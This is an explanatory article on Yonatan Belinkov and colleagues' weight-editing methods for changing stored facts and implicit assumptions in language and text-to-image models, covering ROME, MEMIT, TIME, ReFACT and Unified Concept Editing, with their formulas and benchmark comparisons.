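# Yonatan Belinkov's work on editing concepts and assumptions in text-to-image models

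## How text-to-image models link words to pictures, and how ROME edits a stored fact

A text-to-image diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise step by step, guided by a written prompt. Developers train it on huge collections of captioned images from the web, and from these it learns to fill in details that the prompt leaves open. These details are called implicit assumptions. For example, given "a pack of roses", the model draws red ones. Many implicit assumptions are useful, such as that the sky is blue. Others go out of date, such as what a president looks like, or repeat a stereotype. Stable Diffusion, a popular image model, showed a woman in only 4% of its pictures of a CEO.

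Yonatan Belinkov, a computer scientist at the Technion in Israel, co-authored three methods that change what a trained model draws by rewriting a small part of its weights, the numbers set during training. In the standard example, the editor supplies a source prompt, "a pack of roses", and a destination prompt, "a pack of blue roses". After the edit, the model also draws blue roses for "a vase of roses", even though that prompt doesn't mention blue, while the poppies in "a poppy field" stay red. In a 2024 Technion article, *Correcting Biases and Updating Knowledge in Image Generation Models*, the researchers describe their aim as "a precise method to control the assumptions that the model encodes". They argue that retraining or fine-tuning the model costs far more and doesn't guarantee that it won't pick up new unwanted assumptions.

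Two of the methods come from Belinkov's group. Hadas Orgad and Bahjat Kawar led TIME (Text-to-Image Model Editing), and Dana Arad and Orgad led ReFACT, which updates facts such as who holds an office. Rohit Gandikota, of David Bau's group at Northeastern University, led Unified Concept Editing (UCE), with Orgad, Belinkov, Bau and Joanna Materzyńska of MIT as co-authors. UCE makes many edits at once, for instance to remove artists' styles or offensive content.

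### From prompt to picture

The original experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022. Its text encoder, which processes the prompt first, comes from CLIP, a pair of text and image networks trained to move each caption's vector closer to that of its own image and away from those of other images. The encoder splits the prompt into at most 77 words and word pieces and turns each into an embedding, a vector that represents the piece in its context. As Arad, Orgad and Belinkov (2023) explain in *ReFACT*, each piece can take in information only from the pieces before it. The embedding of "roses" in "a pack of blue roses" therefore already contains some information from "blue", and only the marker at the end of the prompt can gather information from every word.

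The picture starts as random noise. Over 50 steps, a denoising network estimates the remaining noise and removes part of it. The network works on a compressed form of the image, which a decoder expands to 512 by 512 pixels at the end.

Words and picture meet in the network's 16 cross-attention layers. Each layer has a key matrix W_K and a value matrix W_V, which turn every embedding cᵢ of the prompt into a key and a value:

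kᵢ = W_K cᵢ  vᵢ = W_V cᵢ

Each region of the unfinished picture supplies a query, a vector that describes its visual features at that moment. Stack the queries as the rows of a matrix Q, the keys as the rows of K and the values as the rows of V, and let m be the length of a key. The layer then computes

M = softmax(QKᵀ/√m)  O = MV

The softmax function turns each row of the attention map M into weights that add up to one, which set how much each region of the picture draws on each word. The output O gives each region a weighted average of the values. A region that is turning into a petal might put most of its weight on "roses" and so receive mostly that word's value, including its information about colour.

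Only the queries depend on the picture. W_K and W_V compute the keys and values from the text encoder's embeddings of the prompt, so these stay the same at every step, whatever noise the picture started from. Changing these two matrices therefore changes what a word contributes to every picture whose prompt includes it. For this reason, Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023) designed TIME to edit these matrices in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. Across all 16 layers, they make up 2.2% of the diffusion model's parameters. UCE, described in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023), edits the same matrices. ReFACT edits a single layer of the text encoder, one stage earlier.

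### ROME: a layer as a store of facts

These methods took the idea of writing a new association directly into a matrix from work on language models. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau et al., 2022), which Belinkov co-authored, introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle", "is in the city of" and "Seattle". GPT-style models are stacks of layers. In each layer, an attention part moves information between words, and a feedforward part processes each word position separately. ROME edits one matrix, W, in one layer's feedforward part.

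Any matrix can serve as a store of key-value pairs. Put the keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K and the values as the columns of V; then W stores the pairs if WK ≈ V, so that multiplying W by a key returns roughly the right value. In ROME the key encodes the subject and the value encodes what the model recalls about it. (These are not the keys and values of an attention layer, although the words are the same.)

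Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to decide which layer to edit. They ran the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run, they recorded every internal state. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which usually made the model answer incorrectly. In the third run, they kept the noise but restored one recorded state, at one word position and one layer, and let the computation continue. The resulting gain in the probability of "Seattle" is that state's indirect effect. The technique adapts causal mediation analysis, which Jesse Vig, Belinkov and others had applied to gender bias in language models in 2020.

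The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Restoring a single state at layer 15, on the last word piece of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that position, the feedforward contributions peaked at 6.6 points and the attention contributions at 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feedforward layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name.

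The edit itself has to store one new pair (k\*, v\*) exactly while disturbing the old pairs as little as possible. In symbols, it minimises ‖ŴK − V‖ under the condition Ŵk\* = v\*. The answer is a closed-form edit, a weight change that comes directly from a formula:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ  where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

- W is the old matrix and Ŵ the edited one.
- k\* is the key of the subject, and v\* the value that should now come back for it.
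- C = KKᵀ summarises the keys that the layer already handles. Nobody can list those keys, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia text.
- Λ is a column vector, the gap between the wanted output v\* and the present output Wk\*, divided by a number.
- The raised T turns a column into a row, and C⁻¹ is the inverse of C.

The edit works because multiplying Ŵ by k\* cancels the divisor in Λ, which leaves Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*) = v\*. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, which is small when k has little in common with k\*. The method gets its name from the matrix it adds to W, which is a column times a row and so has rank one.

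That leaves the choice of k\* and v\*. For k\*, Meng and colleagues averaged the layer's activations at the last piece of the subject, over texts with 50 different random openings. For v\* they had to search. Gradient descent looks for a vector that makes the model predict the new object when it replaces the layer's output, with a penalty if the model's completions of "[subject] is a" drift. So only the last step of ROME is closed-form. (TIME needs no search, because the destination prompt supplies the wanted keys and values.)

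Meng, Bau and colleagues tested ROME on false facts, which a model cannot have learned in training. Across 7,500 of these edits, GPT-2 XL rated the new answer as more probable than the old in all but a handful of cases, and in 96.4% of cases when the prompt was reworded. For neighbouring subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the old answer remained more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before any edit. Plain fine-tuning of one layer did as well on the edited prompt, but its figure for neighbouring subjects was only 40.4%. An edit can also carry over into other contexts. The project page shows an example from GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome. Given a prompt about travelling to the tower from Berlin, the model writes a text that places it in Rome.

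ROME writes one fact at a time, and in one direction: that the Space Needle is Seattle's landmark and that Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle take two edits. Its successor MEMIT removed the limit on numbers. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, gave up the exact condition Ŵk\* = v\* and minimised the squared error over the old pairs and all the new ones together. The change to the old matrix W₀ becomes

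Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here K₁ holds the new keys and M₁ the new values, and R = M₁ − W₀K₁ is the error the old matrix makes on them. C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over sampled old keys, multiplied by a weight λ. This weight, typically 15,000, sets how strongly the edit protects old associations. MEMIT also spreads the change roughly equally over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J).

The difference between MEMIT and ROME is clear after thousands of edits. After 10,000 MEMIT edits, GPT-J gave the requested answer for 96.7% of the edited facts, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only slightly, from 27.0% to 26.6%. After 10,000 ROME edits, made one after another, it gave the requested answer for 21.0%, fewer than before any edit, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%. UCE later generalised MEMIT's formula for use in image models.

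### Whether tracing shows where to edit

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as confirmation of the tracing, since edits generalised best at the middle layers that tracing had identified. But they had compared averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues made the comparison for each fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, edited each at nine layers, and checked whether an edit worked better where tracing had located the fact.

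The tracing effect did not predict edit success. At layer 6, the default for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. ROME achieved over 96% of the possible improvement at every tested layer but the last, which leaves tracing little to predict. This ceiling effect doesn't seem to explain the result, however, because Hase and colleagues found the same pattern when they scored edits on paraphrases and on neighbouring subjects. They also tried erasing facts and strengthening them, and tracing did not explain more than about 3% of additional variance in any variant.

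Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit at one layer can override what others contribute. The ROME paper had also conjectured that any of the middle feedforward layers could hold any given fact, so the two papers agree more on this than their titles suggest. Hase and colleagues do not dismiss tracing altogether, because it drew attention to the last word piece of the subject, where ROME works better than at other positions.

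Hase and colleagues thank Meng and Bau for discussing the conclusions with them. The closest thing to a reply is *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), by Sen Sharma and Bau, two of the people behind ROME and MEMIT, and their colleague Atkinson. They applied ROME to Mamba, a language model without separate feedforward parts. They accept that the places tracing picks out are not necessarily the best ones to edit, and like Hase and colleagues, they found that edits work over a range of early and middle layers. But location still mattered, in ways consistent with their tracing results. For two of the three matrices they tried, scores dropped after about layer 43, and edits to the third generalised poorly in early layers.

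On this evidence, tracing can roughly indicate which region of a model to edit, but it is a poor guide to the best layer for a particular fact. *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a 2024 survey by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues including Belinkov and Bau, similarly says that whole layers have "little explanatory power" and are more useful as starting points for finer study, or for practical uses such as editing. A successful edit is also weak evidence of where a fact is stored if an edit elsewhere would have worked as well. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) therefore proposes judging a location by the best possible edit there.

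The image methods depend little on the outcome of this dispute. Orgad and colleagues picked the key and value matrices because of their place in the architecture, and Arad and colleagues chose the layer for ReFACT by testing on a validation set. Both groups needed a way to tell whether an edit had worked.

### Measuring an edit

The image papers use three measures taken from the work on language models. Suppose an edit changes "the Prince of Wales" from Prince Charles to Prince William.

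- Efficacy is the share of pictures from the edited prompt that show the wanted change, here Prince William.
- Generality is the share of pictures from related prompts, such as "the Prince of Wales in the park", that show it. The ROME and ReFACT papers say "generalization".
- Specificity is the share of pictures from prompts that should not change that did not. "Prince Harry" should still produce Prince Harry.

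The TIME and ReFACT papers score thousands of pictures using CLIP as a zero-shot classifier, meaning one not trained for this task. CLIP turns each picture and two texts, one for the old result and one for the new, into vectors. The picture's label is the text whose vector is more similar to the picture's. The score is the percentage of pictures with the desired label. Orgad and colleagues generated 24 pictures per test prompt, each from different starting noise. Arad and colleagues generated 25 and used a larger version of CLIP, so scores from the two papers are not strictly comparable.

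In practice, the scale runs from about 10% to 98%. When Orgad and colleagues gave the unedited model the source prompts, CLIP already assigned 10.5% of the pictures to the destination. When they gave it the full destination prompts, the figure was 98.1%. The unedited model scored 90.1% for specificity on prompts that should not change, so about a tenth of the pictures counted as spillover even without an edit.

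Choosing between two labels also fails to detect damage that matches neither label. Arad and colleagues show examples where editing a facial feature changed the face into another person's, and such an image can still count as a success. The classifier is also closely related to the text encoder of the model being tested, so the two may make the same mistakes.

Both papers use two further measures, computed with a standard collection of captioned photographs called MS-COCO, to check whether an edit has harmed the model's pictures in general. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, measures how far the statistics of generated pictures differ from those of real photographs, and lower is better. The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt, by the similarity of their CLIP vectors, and higher is better. The unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 has an FID of 12.67 in both papers, but its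 CLIP score is 31.24 in the TIME paper and 26.50 in the ReFACT paper, so an edited model's CLIP score is informative only when compared with the unedited model's score from the same paper.

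## Changing one default or one fact: TIME and ReFACT

TIME makes the words of the source prompt produce nearly the same keys and values that they produce in the destination prompt. It first pairs each source word with the same word in the destination prompt, so "roses" in "a pack of roses" is paired with "roses" in "a pack of blue roses". TIME discards the embedding of "blue", which has no match, but the destination prompt's embedding of "roses" still carries the colour.

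Let cᵢ be the source embeddings and cᵢ\* their partners from the destination prompt. The unedited matrix supplies the wanted key for each pair, kᵢ\* = W_K cᵢ\*. Orgad and colleagues then choose the new key matrix W′_K that minimises

Σᵢ ‖W′_K cᵢ − kᵢ\*‖² + λ‖W′_K − W_K‖²

The sum pulls the source words towards the wanted keys. The last term penalises any change to the matrix, and the positive number λ sets how heavily. Setting the derivative to zero and solving for W′_K gives a closed-form edit:

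W′_K = (λW_K + Σᵢ kᵢ\*cᵢᵀ)(λI + Σᵢ cᵢcᵢᵀ)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The value matrix is edited the same way. Each layer's edit is independent of the others, so all 16 layers can be edited in parallel, and the full edit takes about 0.4 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

Subtracting W_K from both sides turns this into MEMIT's formula, with λI in place of C₀. C₀ comes from a sample of real text, so it most strongly protects the directions the model uses most, whereas λI protects every direction equally, whether or not any common word lies there.

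### What λ does

If W is the identity matrix, the source embedding is (1, 0) and the destination embedding is (1, 1), then the formula gives a matrix that sends any vector (x, y) to (x, y + x/(1 + λ)). The neighbour in the table stands for a word with a related meaning, which the edit should not affect.

| | Source (1, 0) maps to | Neighbour (0.6, 0.8) maps to |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
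| λ = 0.1 | (1, 0.91) | (0.6, 1.35) |
| λ = 10 | (1, 0.09) | (0.6, 0.85) |

At λ = 0.1 the source almost reaches its destination, but the neighbour also moves a long way because it overlaps with the source in the first coordinate. At λ = 10 the neighbour barely moves, but the edit has almost no effect. Only a vector with no overlap with the source, such as (0, 1), stays exactly where it was.

The effect of λ depends on its size relative to the squared length of the embeddings, which is 1 in this example. Real embeddings seem to be much longer. Orgad and colleagues tested different values on eight validation edits, and generality stayed between 62% and 68% for every λ they tried from 0.01 to 100. At λ = 100,000 it had dropped to 33%. Specificity was 75% there, compared with 65% at λ = 0.1. Below 0.01 the formula became numerically unstable. They chose 0.1 and added three rewordings of each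 prompt, such as "a photo of [prompt]", to the sum.

### TIME on its own test

For the main test they wrote TIMED, a dataset of 147 edits. Each comes with five related prompts whose images should change and five neighbouring prompts whose images should not. After an edit from "a dog" to "a green dog", "a puppy" should give a green puppy, and "a wolf" should still give an ordinary wolf. They dropped 43 edits because the unedited model often failed to draw the result even when the prompt described it explicitly, and TIME can't teach a model to draw something new.

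On the remaining 104, efficacy was 88% and generality 69%, up from 12% before editing. Specificity fell from 90% to 68%, so nearly a third of the pictures from neighbouring prompts counted as changed. Editing did not reduce general picture quality (FID was 12.67 before and 12.10 after). Fine-tuning the text encoder towards the same keys and values took ten minutes per edit instead of a fraction of a second, gave a worse balance of generality and specificity, and often produced incoherent pictures.

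TIME is fast and usually makes the requested edit, but it also changes the images for some prompts that the edit shouldn't affect. One λ also doesn't suit every edit. Orgad and colleagues show some edits that were too weak and others that affected too many prompts.

### ReFACT: replacing the answer

Pairing up words works for "roses" and "blue roses", but not for "the President of the United States" and "Joe Biden", which have no words in common. ReFACT avoids this problem by comparing whole prompts, using the vectors of their end markers.

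Arad and colleagues compute the edit in three steps.

1. The key k\*, as in ROME, is an average over several prompts at the last piece of the subject, here "States".
2. The value v\* comes from a search, again as in ROME, but with a different goal: the new vector at "States" should move the whole prompt's end-marker vector close to that of "Joe Biden".
3. ROME's update writes the pair into the second feedforward matrix of one text-encoder layer, 0.24% of the model's parameters.

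The search in step 2 also pushes the prompt away from other texts. These contrastive examples include the old answer, "Donald Trump", and unrelated captions such as "a cat". Let d₁ be the distance from the prompt's vector to that of the destination, and d₂ to d_N the distances to the contrastive examples. The search minimises

exp(d₁) / Σⱼ exp(dⱼ)

which shrinks as the destination gets closer relative to everything else. Without the contrastive examples, edits worked less well. Arad and colleagues also tried a photograph as the destination. When they edited "a doctor" with a picture of a female doctor, the model drew women with much the same haircut, skin colour and pose. A text destination asks only for the change that it names.

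TIMED contains few facts of this kind, so ReFACT introduces RoAD, the Roles and Appearances Dataset. Each of its 100 entries changes either who holds a role or an object's entire appearance, for example turning apples into avocados. The table gives the paper's results for both datasets.

| Dataset | Model | Efficacy | Generality | Specificity | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMED | Unedited | 4.3% | 6.2% | 95.7% | 12.67 |
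| TIMED | TIME | 83.2% | 64.1% | 76.0% | 12.10 |
| TIMED | ReFACT | 98.2% | 88.0% | 79.2% | 12.48 |
| RoAD | Unedited | 1.2% | 3.8% | 99.4% | 12.67 |
| RoAD | TIME | 52.2% | 42.7% | 75.4% | 17.56 |
| RoAD | ReFACT | 93.4% | 86.8% | 95.4% | 12.47 |

TIME's scores on TIMED differ from those in its own paper by five to eight points, probably because of the larger CLIP classifier. The two methods are only three points apart on specificity, which is too small a gap to mean much given that difference. ReFACT's 24-point lead in generality is much larger and so more meaningful.

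The comparison on RoAD is less even because TIME needs the source and destination prompts to share words, so Arad and colleagues had to adapt it. For roles, they used destinations like "Joe Biden as the President of the United States". For appearances, they let TIME edit only the padding that fills a prompt up to 77 tokens. Some of the resulting images were incoherent, which explains the worse FID. Variants of TIME closer to ReFACT did no better, and they concluded that the difference lies in which part of the model each method edits. But UCE later redirected whole objects and styles by editing the same cross-attention matrices as TIME, so the low scores may have more to do with how TIME pairs words.

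TIME suits adding an attribute to something the model already draws, and ReFACT can also swap one thing or person for another. ReFACT is much slower, at up to two minutes per edit, because it has to search for v\*. It can also alter a celebrity's face when the edit should only add glasses, a problem TIME mostly avoids. Editing a different layer with ReFACT helped little or not at all. Neither method can on its own add a person the model has never seen. Arad and colleagues show only preliminary examples of a workaround, which first uses DreamBooth to fine-tune the model on a few photographs, tying a new token to the person, and then makes that token ReFACT's destination.

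### A later test, and many edits in a row

*Minimal, Local, and Robust* (He, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) compares TIME and ReFACT with a simpler method it introduces, EmbEdit. The text encoder starts by looking up a fixed vector for each word piece in a prompt, before it takes context into account. EmbEdit changes only the vector for the word being edited. To make the model draw polar bears when asked for bears, EmbEdit uses gradient descent to adjust the 768 numbers in the vector for "bear" until the encoder's output for "a photo of bear" is close to its output for "a photo of polar bear". Any prompt without the word "bear" gives exactly the same picture as before.

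They ran single edits, resetting the model each time, and successive edits, which pile up in one model. They also moved to Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a larger model with two text encoders. These are the results on TIMED:

| Test | Method | Efficacy | Generality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single, SD 1.4 | TIME | 87.2% | 69.9% | 66.5% |
| Single, SD 1.4 | EmbEdit | 93.2% | 82.7% | 77.1% |
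| Single, SDXL | TIME | 81.0% | 51.4% | 79.4% |
| Single, SDXL | EmbEdit | 92.9% | 77.9% | 87.7% |
| Successive, SD 1.4 | ReFACT | 76.4% | 70.8% | 74.6% |
| Successive, SD 1.4 | EmbEdit | 96.6% | 86.4% | 69.9% |
| Successive, SDXL | ReFACT | 51.4% | 35.9% | 90.6% |
| Successive, SDXL | EmbEdit | 90.6% | 89.2% | 76.9% |

The first row closely reproduces TIME's original scores. On SDXL, TIME's default λ of 0.1 failed completely. He and colleagues searched for a better value and report 50 as the best, although their appendix describes going up to 10,000. Anyone who moves TIME to another model has to tune λ again. ReFACT kept its Stable Diffusion 1.4 settings on SDXL, which may explain part of its drop there. Its high specificity in that row is not a strong result, because an edit that often fails also leaves the neighbours unchanged.

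EmbEdit's generality scores come from a test that leaves out "puppy", a word that an edit to "dog" cannot affect. He and colleagues removed it on the grounds that the two words mean different things. ReFACT's edit of "a cat" does extend to "kitten". EmbEdit's changes also don't carry over to related facts. When He and colleagues edited the actor Jason Alexander into Tom Hanks, George Costanza, the character Alexander played, did not change. An edit from "ice cream" to "strawberry ice cream" also reddened "a bucket of ice", because it changed the vector for "ice". Arad and colleagues had found the same fault in TIME.

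TIME has no scores for successive edits because both models collapsed and produced only noise. Its FID rose to 243 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 308 on SDXL, against about 40 for the unedited models. This test used fewer pictures than the earlier tests. The collapse may be because, under TIME's formula, each new edit computes its wanted keys with matrices that earlier edits have already distorted. In the small example above, the matrix edited at λ = 0.1 sends (1, 1) to (1, 1.91), so a second edit with the same destination would aim for a second coordinate almost twice as large.

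Orgad and colleagues had instead put 82 assumptions into a single sum, solved it once, and raised λ to 1,000. Efficacy was 89% and generality 75%, but specificity was only 47%. The model still worked, but more than half of the pictures that should have stayed the same changed. TIME is a poor choice for a long list of edits, and applying it repeatedly at the default λ is worse than solving for all the edits together.

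The evidence conflicts on how well ReFACT handles many successive edits. Arad et al. made 90 edits, alternating between TIMED and RoAD in three different orders, and saw only a slight drop in efficacy, generality and specificity. Individual edits could still be lost. After 20 edits, for example, carnations that had been edited into foxgloves came out as other flowers. He et al. measured an efficacy of only 76% on TIMED but 92% on RoAD. On RoAD, ReFACT and EmbEdit were about level on efficacy and generality, while EmbEdit led on specificity, 88% to 80%. The two groups used different classifiers and mixtures of edits, which could explain some of the gap. Both found that ReFACT still works after dozens of edits. Each ReFACT edit takes about 90 seconds, compared with 0.37 seconds for EmbEdit.

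Liu and Wang (2025), in *Towards Robust and Scalable Knowledge Editing in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, address the damage that accumulates over many edits, particularly when changing one fact alters how the model draws other named people or things. Their method penalizes such changes and projects each edit onto a null space, the set of directions in which changing a matrix doesn't affect its output for the inputs to be preserved. They report precise edits at large scale with unrelated content intact. The projection directly targets the weakness of λI because it distinguishes directions by whether changes in them affect those inputs.

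### Where the knowledge sits

Edits to the starting vectors, the text encoder and the cross-attention layers can all turn the same roses blue. A successful edit in one place therefore can't show that the model stores the colour there, an objection Hase and colleagues raised for language models. ReFACT's layer search also supports this objection. Arad and colleagues tried layers 0 to 10 of the text encoder, and the combined score for generality and specificity ranged only from 0.76 to 0.82 on the validation edits from TIMED and from 0.88 to 0.96 on RoAD. They chose layer 9 for TIMED and layer 7 for RoAD, but the differences between layers are small given how few validation edits there were.

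The depth of the edited layer can matter for some kinds of content, even if it hardly matters for colours. When Arad and colleagues edited the model one layer at a time to make doctors show each of six emotions, the expressions were clearest after edits to the lower layers.

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, used causal tracing to reach a much more precise answer. They traced objects, styles, colours and actions, and scored each restored picture by how well it matched the prompt. In the denoising network, many layers could restore the picture, but most cross-attention layers could not. In the text encoder, only the attention part of the first layer could, at the last token of the subject. They then edited that part's output matrix with Diff-QuickFix, which uses the same kind of formula as TIME. These edits worked, while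 edits to the attention parts of the later layers (1 to 11) did not.

This seems to contradict both TIME and ReFACT, but the experiments differ in important ways. Tracing restores one cross-attention layer while the others still receive the noisy prompt, whereas TIME edits all 16 together. Diff-QuickFix gives a layer only the output it would normally produce for the destination prompt. ReFACT searches for whatever vector will change the encoder's final output, so it can override the other layers from almost any layer. ReFACT also edits the feedforward part. Tracing may well have found where Stable Diffusion's text encoder normally picks up the subject, but that doesn't show where an edit has to go.

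Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, did not find this single state in SDXL or DeepFloyd, and suggest that it appears only when a model uses one CLIP text encoder by itself. They then fed a different prompt to a few neighbouring cross-attention layers and the original prompt to the rest, and found that a few layers did control the result. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two layers starting at layer 6 were enough to change objects and facts, and two starting at layer 8 changed style. In DeepFloyd, the location varied with the prompt, from layer 6 for the British monarch to layer 12 for the American president.

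Even in newer models that handle text and pictures in one shared network, an edit that changes a written answer often fails to change the picture. In *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) edited such models' written answers, for instance to make apples blue, and then asked for a picture without naming the colour. After MEMIT edits, BLIP3o-4B wrote the new answer for 69% of the edits, but only 15% of its pictures showed it. The best method they tried reached 18.5% for pictures. Having the model write out the relevant fact before drawing raised this share for every combination of model and method, by up to 18.6 points. Gao and colleagues attribute the gap to the pathway from text to picture, where a change large enough to alter a written answer can be too weak, or point in the wrong direction, by the time it reaches the part of the model that draws.

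## Removing many concepts at once: Unified Concept Editing

TIME's λ protects every direction of the embedding space equally. UCE instead lets the editor name what to protect. It takes two lists: an edit set E of concepts to change, and a preservation set P of concepts whose keys and values should stay as they are. Gandikota and colleagues look for the matrix W that minimises

Σᵢ ‖Wcᵢ − vᵢ\*‖² + Σⱼ ‖Wcⱼ − W₀cⱼ‖²

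Here i runs over the edit set and j over the preservation set. W₀ is the old key or value matrix, c is a concept's embedding, and vᵢ\* is the output that an edited concept should produce. The first sum pulls the edited concepts towards their new outputs, and the second holds the preserved concepts to their old ones. Setting the derivative to zero again gives a closed-form edit:

W = (Σᵢ vᵢ\*cᵢᵀ + Σⱼ W₀cⱼcⱼᵀ)(Σᵢ cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σⱼ cⱼcⱼᵀ)⁻¹

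The inverse exists only if the listed embeddings span the whole space. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, an embedding has 768 numbers, and each concept adds at most one new direction. UCE adds an artificial "concept" along each of the 768 coordinate axes so that the inverse exists even when the list is short.

If the preservation set contains only these axes, each with weight λ, then Σⱼ cⱼcⱼᵀ becomes λI and the formula is the same as TIME's. Subtracting W₀ from both sides gives MEMIT's update, with Σⱼ cⱼcⱼᵀ in place of C₀. In these terms, the three methods differ in how they set this matrix. TIME uses λI, MEMIT computes it from sampled text, and UCE computes it from the concepts the editor chooses to preserve.

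The equivalence is only algebraic. The methods for language and for images differ in where they get their target outputs and which matrices they edit. ROME has to search for each new value, whereas UCE uses the output that the old matrix already gives for another concept. MEMIT edits feedforward layers, while UCE edits cross-attention layers. MEMIT's success with 10,000 facts is therefore no evidence that UCE can handle 10,000 concepts.

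### Why the preservation set has to be long

In the two-dimensional example, the old matrix was the identity and the source (1, 0) was supposed to move to (1, 1). Suppose the editor now also preserves the neighbour (0.6, 0.8), with no other term in the sum. One matrix, with columns (1, 1) and (0, 0.25), satisfies both conditions exactly. It sends the neighbour to 0.6 × (1, 1) + 0.8 × (0, 0.25), which is still (0.6, 0.8).

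But the second column is also the output for (0, 1). That vector is orthogonal to the source, and TIME left it unchanged. Here it shrinks to a quarter of its length, because the edit's effect on the neighbour can only be cancelled by subtracting from the output for (0, 1). The editor didn't list (0, 1) as a concept to preserve, so no term in the sum penalises the damage.

Adding (0, 1) to the list helps, at a price:

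| Preserved | Source (1, 0) maps to | Neighbour (0.6, 0.8) maps to | Unrelated (0, 1) maps to |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.25) |
| (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) | (1, 0.82) | (0.6, 1.10) | (0, 0.76) |

Two dimensions are too few to satisfy all three constraints exactly, so the formula spreads the error among them. The edit falls short, and both "preserved" vectors move. A 768-dimensional space can satisfy far more constraints before this happens, but a model also represents far more than 768 concepts.

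Gandikota and colleagues measured how long the list of preserved concepts has to be for artists' styles. They erased ten artists, varied the number they preserved, and tested 100 other artists who were on neither list. They measured how much the pictures changed with LPIPS, which scores how different two pictures look. With 500 or more preserved artists, the edit hardly affected the 100 others. This makes sense if styles share directions, because preserving enough styles would also preserve most of the directions that other styles use.

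### Erasing artists, objects and nudity

The formula's effect depends on which destination supplies vᵢ\*. To erase an artist's style, the editor redirects the artist's name to a general word such as "art". For nudity and other offensive content, a use Gandikota and colleagues call moderation, the editor redirects the word to the empty prompt, so the word contributes no more than having no text would. A third use, balancing gender and race, needs targets that the program adjusts as it runs. When a name has several word pieces, UCE edits only the last.

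In the largest test, the researchers took 1,000 artists, erased some and preserved the rest. They then checked the model's general quality on prompts from MS-COCO.

| Artists erased | FID | CLIP score | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.49 | 31.32 | – |
| 50 | 15.10 | 31.22 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 15.09 | 30.08 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 72.40 | 21.06 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 85.48 | 16.79 | 0.47 |

Image quality holds with up to 100 artists erased, although by then the model no longer draws quite the same picture for a given prompt and starting noise. At 500, quality collapses. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that the model needs a critical mass of artists to draw well at all. This is hard to judge because each additional erased artist also leaves the preservation set. But the shorter preservation list can't be the whole explanation, since 500 preserved artists were enough to protect other styles when only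 ten were erased. Another possible reason is that redirecting 500 names to one word requires the matrix to give the same output for 500 different inputs, which may leave too little room for everything else in a space of 768 dimensions.

The second test erased objects one at a time, without a preservation set. The objects were ten classes from ImageNet, a standard image collection, including the church, the golf ball and the tench (a fish). A classifier recognised the object in 78.2% of the unedited model's pictures, compared with 2.6% after UCE and 12.6% after ESD-u, an earlier fine-tuning method from Bau's group. The difference between the two methods was greatest for churches, where ESD-u often removed the crosses and the tinted windows but left the building. Accuracy on the other nine classes was 79.8% after UCE, slightly above the unedited model's 78.2%, and 63.2% after ESD-u. When UCE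 erased all ten classes together, the classifier recognised the objects in 4.0% of pictures. However, this is an easy test of side effects, because a tench has little in common with a French horn or a petrol pump.

UCE was less thorough than ESD-u at removing nudity. On 4,703 prompts from I2P, a collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, a detector flagged 49% fewer pictures after editing with UCE and 64% fewer with ESD-u. Gandikota and colleagues attribute this to how much of the model each method changes, since ESD-u fine-tunes everything except the cross-attention layers. ESD-u also altered ordinary pictures more, with an LPIPS of 0.23 against 0.12 for UCE. When they combined UCE's nudity edit with erasing 100 artists and balancing 35 professions in one model, the reduction was 58%, so the edits did not interfere with each other here.

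### What a broader benchmark found

In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) tested UCE and four other methods on 206 concepts, again using Stable Diffusion 1.4 for UCE. They prompted for each concept by name and by description, and checked concepts similar to the erased one separately from random ones.

After UCE erased an everyday object, the object was missing from 82.6% of pictures whose prompts named it, and from 73.8% when a long description replaced the name. The second figure overstates the edit's effect, because the unedited model already failed to draw the object from 23.2% of the long descriptions. An erased concept can often be recovered, so the object's absence from a picture does not prove that the edit removed the knowledge from the model.

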